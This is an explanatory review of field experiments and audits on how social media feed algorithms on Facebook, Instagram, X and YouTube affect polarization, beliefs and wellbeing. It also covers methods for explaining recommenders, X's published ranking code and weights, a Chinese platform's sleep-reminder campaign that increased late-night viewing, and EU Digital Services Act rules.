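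Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how people feel about their own party and the other one. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers often report effects in standard deviations. If answers follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, and an effect of 0.03 moves them to about the 51st.

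### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, a team that included academics and Meta employees gave some consenting users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) reports a 21% drop on Facebook. Eckles, who had worked at Facebook, had predicted 8%. He suggests the effect built up over the months, because people who logged in less also posted less, received fewer likes and comments, and so logged in even less.

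Chronological feeds also contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they contained less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, views on political issues or other key attitudes. Participants' knowledge of the news fell by 0.035 standard deviations, but the drop was not significant after the researchers weighted the sample to represent American users.

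Other experiments in the same project changed the ranked feed instead of removing it. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that cut the content some of them saw from like-minded sources by about a third. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. In another experiment, removing reshared posts lowered news knowledge by 0.07 standard deviations but did not detectably change polarization.

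*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), the project's newest paper, tested removing posts from sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Nearly 16,000 people took part, and half of them had these posts removed for three months, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu. Their exposure to these sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform.

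The treatment was small, however. A typical participant on Facebook saw about 250 posts a day and lost about three of them. Exposure was also uneven, with 23% of American Facebook accounts receiving nearly 80% of the content from these sources. Attitudes did not change among the heaviest consumers either, but the estimates for them are less precise.

### What these experiments could have missed

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% smaller in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. But the ranked feed differed from Facebook's normal one because Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims, which Guess and colleagues did not report. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data from Meta to estimate that the share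 of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. The emergency changes could therefore explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of untrustworthy content differs from the original definition and that the two periods do not match exactly. They also quote Guess and colleagues' caution that a different ranking system might have given different results. The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation. It is less directly relevant to the finding that attitudes did not change, although a normal feed with more false content might have affected people more.

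The experiments were also too small to detect some important effects. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) points out that the margin of error for affective polarization was about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, an average of 0.0275 a year, so an experiment could miss an effect as large as an average year's growth.

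Cunningham also argues that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what these experiments would measure, because they changed each participant's feed but not their friends' and family's, and the average participant answered the survey after only about six weeks. If the true effect of changing one person's feed were 0.03 standard deviations and the total effect were 20 times that, the total would be 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the 40-year growth in polarization. But he thinks social media probably did not cause most of that growth, because polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, rose most among groups that used the internet least, and did not rise consistently in other countries.

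As Milli and colleagues note, changing some people's feeds also cannot show how ranking affects what politicians and publishers write. When Facebook changed its ranking formula in 2018, political parties reported writing more negative posts. All participants in an experiment see posts written for the algorithm that most users have, so comparing them does not measure this effect.

Meta's role has drawn criticism too. The 2026 paper has 30 authors, 12 of whom are current or former Meta employees. The lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text, but the project's independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission".

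### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who finished spent an average of about seven weeks in the study.

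Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure what happens when a person who has been using one feed switches to the other. These are the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
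| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news views combined, in a conservative direction | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Of the users who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm changed people's opinions on particular issues, but not which party they identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

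The estimated effects of switching the algorithmic feed on come from only about 1,200 people. The estimate for the combined index is 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. About 3,800 people started on the algorithmic feed, so the estimate for switching it off is more precise, enough to rule out a shift back of the same size.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. A browser extension collected the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. The algorithmic feed had a slightly larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% versus 15%) and nearly the same share of liberal posts (33% versus 32%). It also had fewer posts from news organizations (11% versus 27%) and more from political activists (27% versus about 22%).

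People who switched to the algorithm then followed more conservative activists. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were about 60% more common in the chronological feed these people would have seen than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This estimate comes from a small subsample, but it shows how an algorithm's influence could persist after someone turns it off. Long-term users of the algorithmic feed may already have followed the accounts it introduced, so a chronological feed would have kept showing them those accounts' posts.

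The same process may explain why switching off Facebook's algorithm had no detectable effect on attitudes. Testing this would require switching on the ranked feed for people who had not been using it, which the Meta experiments did not do.

The people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and they tended to be older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers got similar results after reweighting the data to match the two groups on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a greater desire for control. The changes also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents.

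Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests that the algorithm promoted engaging posts that happened to be conservative. Optimising for engagement could favour a different side in another country or year.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things about a feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved only one type of post. Their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as people opened it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices.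 The researchers moved posts that expressed at least four.

The study included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. After three days with a normal feed, some participants saw fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more, while control groups kept the normal feed. Compared with their control groups, participants who saw fewer ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift to about three years of change in national polarization. However, the confidence intervals nearly reach zero, and according to the release on EurekAlert!, a research news service, nobody knows whether the effects last.

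In short in-feed surveys, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. People who saw more of them reported being angrier and sadder. A survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions, so these changes were probably brief. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly either.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer study, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025, with a sample of 9,386 people. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from a wide range of reliable outlets. The browser extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones.

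Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer. The two rankings just described had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044. Stray and colleagues planned to test ten outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance. But all five rankings reduced polarization, and the size of the effect is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found.

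The Meta experiments could have missed an effect of 0.027, so this result does not contradict them. Together, the results suggest that a feed's ranking can change how people feel about the other party, but only slightly over weeks or months.

The new rankings reduced active use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but raised use of X by 0.32 minutes. So at least on X, the existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there, and a less divisive feed did not reduce it. But participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranking that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes.

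### YouTube and radicalization

Critics of YouTube have long claimed that its recommendations lead people to increasingly extreme videos. Watch histories alone cannot separate the effect of recommendations from people's own choices. Audits with automated accounts record what YouTube recommends but do not show what a real person would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods. They took real viewing histories from late 2021 and 2022 and had four automated accounts, or bots, watch the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed the recommendations by simple rules, such as always choosing the top video in the sidebar. If recommendations were pulling people towards extremes, the three bots that followed recommendations should have watched more partisan videos than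 the bot that copied the person.

In a 2024 study of YouTube, bots copied real users' viewing histories and then followed only the recommendations. The videos they watched were less partisan than the ones the users went on to choose. The difference was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In a second experiment, after bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos, far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

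The method has limits. Real viewers do not choose by a fixed rule and may pick the one extreme video in a list of moderate ones. The person's original history may include videos that YouTube had recommended, so it does not represent what they would have watched without recommendations. YouTube had also changed its algorithm in 2019, so the results don't show how the older system behaved.

Other audits reached different conclusions. In one, researchers used 100,000 automated accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content, according to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The results may differ partly because of what the bots watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that some earlier audits gave their bots much more extreme viewing histories than any real user has.

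Liu and colleagues measured users' beliefs, which neither kind of audit does. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people, on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos in a row. For some, three of every four recommendations took the same side as the last video, while others got an even split. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. In the fourth experiment, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no substantial effect either.

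The starting video did affect the views of moderates, so the surveys could detect some persuasion. But each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, vulnerable group.

### Wellbeing and compulsive use

Some of the best evidence on wellbeing comes from paying people to leave a platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which about 35,000 people agreed to deactivate Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Researchers randomly assigned about a quarter of them to stay off for six weeks and the rest for one week.

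The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by about 0.06 standard deviations, and the break from Instagram improved it by about 0.04. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) objects to the attention these small effects received. It points out that the Instagram result was not significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, and that neither break had a detectable effect on anxiety when anxiety was considered separately.

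Deactivation also removes advertising, group chats and messages from friends, so deactivation studies measure the effect of the whole platform. The experiments on ranking found no significant effect on wellbeing, but they could have missed a small one. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching on X's algorithm changed a measure of low wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.07. An effect as large as that of leaving Facebook would fit within this margin, although the two studies measured wellbeing differently.

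Evidence on compulsive use is weaker. The fall in time on Facebook does not show whether people had been using it more than they wanted. To measure compulsion, researchers would also have to ask people how much they had intended to use the app, or offer them a way to limit their use and see whether they took it. The participants in these field experiments were adults, while the lawsuit that Meta settled in August 2026 concerned teenagers.

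### Does a larger or more capable model do more harm?

These field experiments compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, or one ranking with another. None compares a small model with a large one. Switching from a chronological feed to X's algorithm introduces a model, an objective and posts from accounts the person does not follow, all at once, so the result cannot show how much the model's size or accuracy contributed.

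The systems have also changed. Meta's main experiments date from 2020, before it introduced generative recommenders. The data from X span 2023 to early 2025 and predate the transformer-based system whose code X released in 2026. The newer system might influence people more because it predicts their reactions better, or less because its weights or content differ, and we can't tell which from an effect measured in 2023.

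Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, varied the type of model while measuring one kind of potential harm. They took 9,848 short viewing sessions based on 97 people's YouTube histories, along with up to 30 videos that YouTube had recommended in each, and reordered the recommendations in several ways. A simple method ranked videos by how close their embeddings were to those of the person's recent videos. Three language models used summaries of the videos to rank them to suit the person. The models were GPT-4o-mini, the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and Qwen3.8, a recent open-weight model.

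For sessions with conservative histories, the researchers calculated the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video would rank above another video. A value of 0.5 means that the ranking neither promotes nor demotes such videos. They also tried a second set of instructions, which asked the language models to offer more varied views and demote conspiratorial or extreme content:

| Ranking method | Personalization only | With added instructions |
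|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | not tested |
| Embedding similarity | 0.68 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

Capability did not predict harm. The embedding method promoted problematic videos the most, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly promote them. Both newer language models matched people's later viewing better than GPT-4o-mini did, but they treated extreme videos very differently. Ghasemian and colleagues suspect that safety training explains GPT-5.6 Sol's result. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan videos.

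The added instructions had a larger effect than the choice of language model. They lowered the probability by 0.18 to 0.33, while the three models differed by at most 0.12 with the original instructions. The added instructions also made the rankings match people's interests less closely, but still about as well as YouTube's own order did, or better.

These models differ in training and developer as well as size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Human reviewers also agreed with only 62% of the classifier's "conspiratorial or extreme" labels. No one watched the reordered lists, so the results do not show whether any of these models would have changed a viewer's beliefs.

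## Can anyone understand and correct a large recommender?

To correct a recommender, someone has to find out why it chose what it did, change something, and check that the change worked. Elaine Rich could do this alone with Grundy in 1979. Engineers at a modern platform can still change a great deal, but the reasons for a particular recommendation now lie mostly in numbers learned from data rather than written by a person.

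### What each generation can explain

Grundy stored the rule behind each entry in a user's profile, and Tapestry identified the filter that had selected each message. Amazon's item-to-item method can identify exactly which past purchase led to a suggestion, because the score is a sum with one term for each purchase. GroupLens could in principle list the neighbours behind a prediction just as exactly, but learning that a stranger liked an article would not help most people.

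Matrix factorization allows two kinds of explanation. An engineer can split a score into the contribution of each dimension, but can attach a convincing label to only some of the dimensions. The other kind goes back to the user's own ratings. If the film vectors *q* stay fixed, the vector that minimizes the usual loss for one user has an exact formula, and so does the prediction for film *i*:

$$p_u \cdot q_i = \sum_{j} \Big[\, q_i^{\top}\big(\textstyle\sum_k q_k q_k^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} q_j \Big]\; r_{uj}$$

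Here *r* is the user's rating of film *j* after subtracting the mean and biases, *j* and *k* run over the films the user has rated, and *I* is the identity matrix. The part in square brackets works as a similarity between films *i* and *j*, adjusted for the other films the user has rated. The software can therefore report that a high rating for one thriller added 0.3 stars to the prediction and a low rating for another subtracted 0.1. The same method can't explain why the two thrillers have similar vectors, because that depends on everyone's ratings.

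A deep model's output is no longer a sum over past choices, so engineers use attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed. The simplest method removes one item from a person's history, runs the model again, and records the change. The results can be badly wrong when items overlap. Suppose someone has watched two chess videos, and the model is predicting whether they will click on a third. It predicts a 90% chance if their history contains at least one of the first two, and 20% if it contains neither. Removing either video alone doesn't change the prediction, so the method gives each a contribution of zero, although removing both would lower the prediction by 70 percentage points.

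The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, handles this case better. It is an item's average contribution when the items are added one at a time, in every possible order. Whichever chess video comes first adds 70 points and the other adds none, so each gets 35. A history of 1,000 items has too many orders to try, so software estimates the value from a sample of them.

An attribution also needs to be tested for faithfulness, meaning whether it describes what the model did. One test deletes the items that the attribution method ranked highest and checks whether the prediction changes more than when the same number of items are deleted at random. This test is imperfect, because a history with missing items may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may behave oddly for that reason alone. Attention weights need the same testing before they are read as reasons for a prediction.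 Alibaba's Deep Interest Network gives a weight to every past purchase, but later layers can cancel the effect of a heavily weighted item. A transformer also mixes information about items many times before it produces an answer.

Attribution explains one prediction at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts that a model uses in general. It takes the list of numbers *x* that the model computes internally for a user and translates it into a longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero:

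$$z = \max(0,\; Wx + b), \qquad \text{minimize}\;\; \lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimize the loss. The first part of the loss penalizes errors in reconstructing *x*, and the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero. A nonzero entry may then stand for something recognizable, such as an interest in chess. An engineer can set that entry to zero, reconstruct *x*, and check whether chess videos disappear from the recommendations while everything else stays the same.

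Researchers developed this technique mainly for language models and have also tried it on recommenders. A label that fits an entry's strongest examples may not fit its weaker ones. The reconstruction also leaves out part of *x*, so whatever the model does with that part stays unexplained. Finding an entry for chess explains little of a whole feed, which also depends on the weights, multipliers and filters applied to the model's predictions before anyone sees a post.

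### X's code from 2023 to May 2026

X has published its recommender code from before and after it replaced hand-engineered features with a transformer. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a newsletter post by helloai, compares the March 2023 code to a city that different teams built in layers over a decade, with many separate services and hundreds of these features.

Messing noted that that release lacked key parameters, sets of features, the trained models and the data. Outsiders could still learn something from the names of its parts. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, social scientist Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones. If the newer transformer has learned to favour some group of accounts, outsiders won't be able to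 find that preference by reading the code.

X says its newer code removes every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, and relies instead on a transformer that works from the sequence of a user's past actions. X says this also simplified its data pipelines and servers. The new code is easier to follow than a large collection of separate services, but more of what determines the feed is now in the transformer's parameters rather than in the code.

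John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made this objection in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Thickstun called the January release "redacted" and said that decisions were moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers". X had published the action weights in 2023 but left them out of this release "for security reasons". It also left out the training data and the trained model. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, said the release did not contain enough to reproduce X's recommendations.

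Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the old system had scored posts by their actual numbers of likes and shares. This overstates the change, because Twitter's 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. The larger difference is that the new model works from a sequence of a user's actions instead of hand-engineered features. An auditor can check how changing a hand-engineered feature, such as how often a user replies to a certain author, affects the ranking, but a sequence of actions has no single entry for that habit.

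X did not keep to its update schedule. On January 10, Musk promised to publish the code within a week and then again every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published the code on January 20, and four more releases would have been due by mid-May. X's description of the code as of May 15 lists one update, dated the same day.

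The May update added a trained model that researchers could run, which they had asked for. It is a small version of the full model, with two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, and the download is about 3 gigabytes. Anyone can use it to run retrieval and ranking from start to finish, study how the parts fit together, or try out an attribution method. But its predictions about a given post may not match the full model's, so it can't show why a real user saw that post.

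X also added Grox, a set of programs that sort posts into categories, detect spam and enforce the site's rules. It added code that places ads between posts as well. Much of the feed therefore still depended on decisions people had written down. X's claim to have removed hand-made features was about how the system judges relevance.

### The August 2026 release

In July 2026, Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review. Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August 13 release went much further, making the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

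Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on the release, describes what was new. X published the programs that train and run its full-size transformer, artificial data for experiments, the filters that hide posts, and the action weights that it had withheld in January. These are most of the weights:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sharing the post by copying its link | 20 |
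| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply now counts 10 times as much as a like, down from 27 times in 2023. Nobody outside the company could have worked out this substantial change from the January code.

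Readers immediately misunderstood the table. They divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained the next day that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts, and that a report is on average more than 1,000 times less likely than a like. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, that chance adds 0.025 to the post's score. If the chance of a report is 1,000 times smaller, or 0.005%, it subtracts about 0.012, less than half as much. Even a complete list of weights can mislead readers who do not know how large the predictions usually are.

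The score is not the last step. Antipov reports several adjustments that X applies afterwards:

- Posts from accounts the user does not follow have their scores multiplied by 0.75.
- Each further post by the same author gets a smaller multiplier, which decays by a factor of 0.5 but never goes below 0.25.
- A separate program then reorders the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike.
- Some posts by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers move up towards about 15th or 16th place if they are less than a day old and few people have seen them. The exact treatment depends partly on which experiment a user is in.

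X's staff can adjust these numbers as easily as the weights. If one author fills the screen, they can strengthen the penalty for repetition. They have much less control over the predictions. If the transformer overestimated how much new users like angry political posts, changing the weight on likes would affect posts on every subject. A targeted fix would instead need different training data, another round of training, or a filter outside the model.

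X has many such filters. They remove posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and posts with words the user has muted. Other programs attach labels for spam, malicious links, graphic violence and much else. Some labels leave a post visible to the author's followers but stop the system from recommending it to strangers. This would explain why some authors suddenly lose new readers while their followers keep responding.

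X began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where users can download a summary of the labels that its systems applied to their account and posts over the past month. Social Media Today reports that the test covered a random group of accounts at least a year old, and Slashdot's excerpt adds that users need to have posted at least 10 times in the past month. A label names a rule, which is the kind of explanation that Grundy could give. Users can learn from the file that a rule limited their reach, but not why a post that broke no rule scored low, which is probably the more common disappointment.

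The August release also suggests that one transformer did not replace everything. SimClusters, which was in the 2023 code, still finds posts from accounts that a user does not follow, alongside the transformer-based search. The May copy of X's code was entirely in Rust and Python, but Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that the August code was about 24% Scala and nearly 8% Java. Scala was the main language of the 2023 services, so the simple code of January and May may have left out older parts that were still running.

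### What publication leaves out

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could give the code and their own account data to a language model and ask what affects their posts. A language model could explain the rules and might find a label or multiplier that applies, but it could not recover the transformer's predictions. According to the anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026), X did not publish the full model's trained parameters. If that is right, an outsider can calculate a score from a set of probabilities but cannot find out what probabilities the transformer predicted.

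The guide says that X also withheld the instructions it gives to its content classifiers, the auction that selects ads, and the program that assembles each user's history of actions, and that it replaced several severity thresholds with the placeholder 9.99. Some omissions are easy to justify. Spammers would like to know the thresholds, and publishing the real training data would reveal people's private behaviour. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that researchers need to know about the training data because a model trained on biased data may stay biased whatever else a company does. A summary of how X selects and weights its training examples would meet part of this need without exposing anyone.

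Nobody can tell from published code alone whether a company runs it. Musk seems to have accepted this in July, when he promised that outside reviewers would check whether the working system matched the public version (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). According to Pensler, X let some unnamed researchers see the August code before publication. Reading the code early would not show them whether X's servers run it.

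The published numbers also go out of date. On October 20, two months after the release, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes, which would make the feed rely less on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. An audit of the August weights may therefore no longer describe the current feed.

An auditor who wants to know how the feed affects people would also need an experiment. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that, with the 2023 code, only the company could find out how much reach a boosted score brings, by running an A/B test.

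### How reminders to sleep increased late-night viewing

Sometimes a company knows exactly what it changed and still gets the opposite of what it wanted. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos of less than 30 seconds telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

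The campaign began on April 29, 2022, and lasted until May 6. A random tenth of the platform's users formed the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small constant to the score of every sleep reminder for these users:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{user}, \text{video}, \text{context}) + b$$

The extra *b* made a reminder more likely to reach the feed but did not guarantee it. Once a reminder had appeared, the system stopped adding *b* for that user, so each person got at most one boosted video. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

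Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the rest. During the campaign, the treatment group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. The overall increase would be a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours a day on the app.

These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. Only 18.5% of the treatment group had one in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference in use, the effect on the people who saw one because of the boost was about six times the average. The researchers estimate that these people's late-night use rose by 93% and their total use by 13.5%.

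The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference became undetectable, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign caused these increases. As expected, people in the treatment group who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change, and the groups had behaved almost identically in the week before the campaign.

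Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from how people responded. Suppose a user would enjoy celebrity videos but the system underestimates this. It shows the user few of them, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The system ordinarily stays in what the researchers call an "inaction zone", where the evidence is too weak to change its policy. The boost put a celebrity in the user's feed anyway, the user responded well, and the system began to recommend more related material. Engineers use "exploration" to mean showing a user something uncertain in order to learn about it, and the researchers describe the campaign as "forced exploration".

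On this account, the system learned what people would watch, not that they should stay up, and its objective led it to use what it had learned to increase viewing. The platform scores videos by predicted viewing time, likes, shares and similar actions, weighted to suit its business goals, and the campaign did not change this formula.

The contents of people's feeds support the explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of the treatment group's recommendations rose by 3.9%, astrology's by 3.0% and anime's by 2.5%, while books' share fell by 2.4% and cars' by 1.8%. These are relative changes, so games rose from about 3.9% of the feed to only 4.1%. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos.

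The researchers also considered whether the videos had acted as advertisements, making people want more celebrity entertainment. If so, people should have become especially likely to watch the related categories when the feed offered them, but they became slightly more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, with no clear link to celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change, so the campaign apparently did not make people like the app more in general.

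Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change among people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content before, because the system had the most left to learn about them. The estimates fit this pattern, as the celebrity share rose by 1.7% in the middle group and 0.6% in the lowest, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the weeks after the campaign, far less than the share of games, which is odd if the system mainly learned that people like celebrities.

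It is also surprising that one short video per person could teach the system so much. Some people may instead have found the reminders charming, stayed up a little longer, and watched what people generally watch at night. The system would then have learned their late-night habits. This would still be a feedback loop, but it would not require any hidden taste for celebrities. Luo and colleagues could not see what the model had learned because they had no access to its internal estimates.

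Another experiment could separate these explanations. The platform would show reminders to two randomly chosen groups but exclude one group's responses from the training data. If late-night viewing returned to normal only in that group, the recommender's learning would be responsible. If it stayed high in both, the videos must have changed the viewers directly.

The researchers note that data from the treatment group also trained parts of the model that serve everyone. This probably spread some of the effect to the control group and made the measured difference smaller than the true effect. They did not measure sleep, satisfaction or health, so the extra viewing may have included videos that people were glad to find. But the campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, and it failed to do that.

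This mechanism does not require a large model. An item-to-item table would also reflect a boost to a video if engineers rebuilt the table from the new viewing data. But larger systems tend to have frequent retraining and detailed histories, which make it easier for the effects of a temporary change to persist. An engineer who tests a wellbeing feature for one week may never see its main effect if that effect appears only after the system retrains.

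### Legal duties to explain, assess and offer a choice

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, imposes duties on platforms in these areas. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission can fine these companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to state the main parameters of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. It does not require the platform to publish code or weights. This requirement suits a system of hand-engineered features, because the company can list the important ones. For a transformer that works from a sequence of actions, a truthful description could be little more than "what you did before",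 which would tell users almost nothing about how to change their feeds.

A very large platform must assess and reduce certain risks even if no one can understand its model. At least once a year, and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on these risks, it must assess how its design and algorithms could contribute to illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental wellbeing. It must reduce the risks it finds, for example by testing and adapting its recommender, and pay for an independent audit every year.

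These platforms must also explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders to regulators on request. Approved researchers can apply for data to study the risks, and since October 29, 2025, detailed EU rules have governed applications for data that are not public. A record of what the system showed each user and what the user did next would help much more than publishing more code, as X did, because code would not reveal how recommendations affect people. The record would be especially useful with the results of the company's own A/B tests.

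Article 38 gives users a remedy that requires no understanding of the model. A very large platform must offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A chronological feed is the usual example. Facebook and Instagram had such feeds, but they were hard to reach and the apps kept switching back to the profiled ones. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy for Dutch users to find and to keep it on once they had chosen it.

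A feed without profiling may not undo a recommender's past influence, as the 2023 experiment on X suggests, and some other risks remain. But having the option lets people refuse a system whose choices they can't inspect.

In December 2025, the Commission issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million for misleading users with its paid blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public archive of ads, and obstructing researchers' access to public data. That fine had little to do with ranking, but in January 2026 the Commission extended an older investigation of X to cover how the company manages the risks from its recommenders, including the switch to a Grok-based system. The Commission can demand internal documents in its investigation, a power that Thickstun and Lazzaroni do not have.

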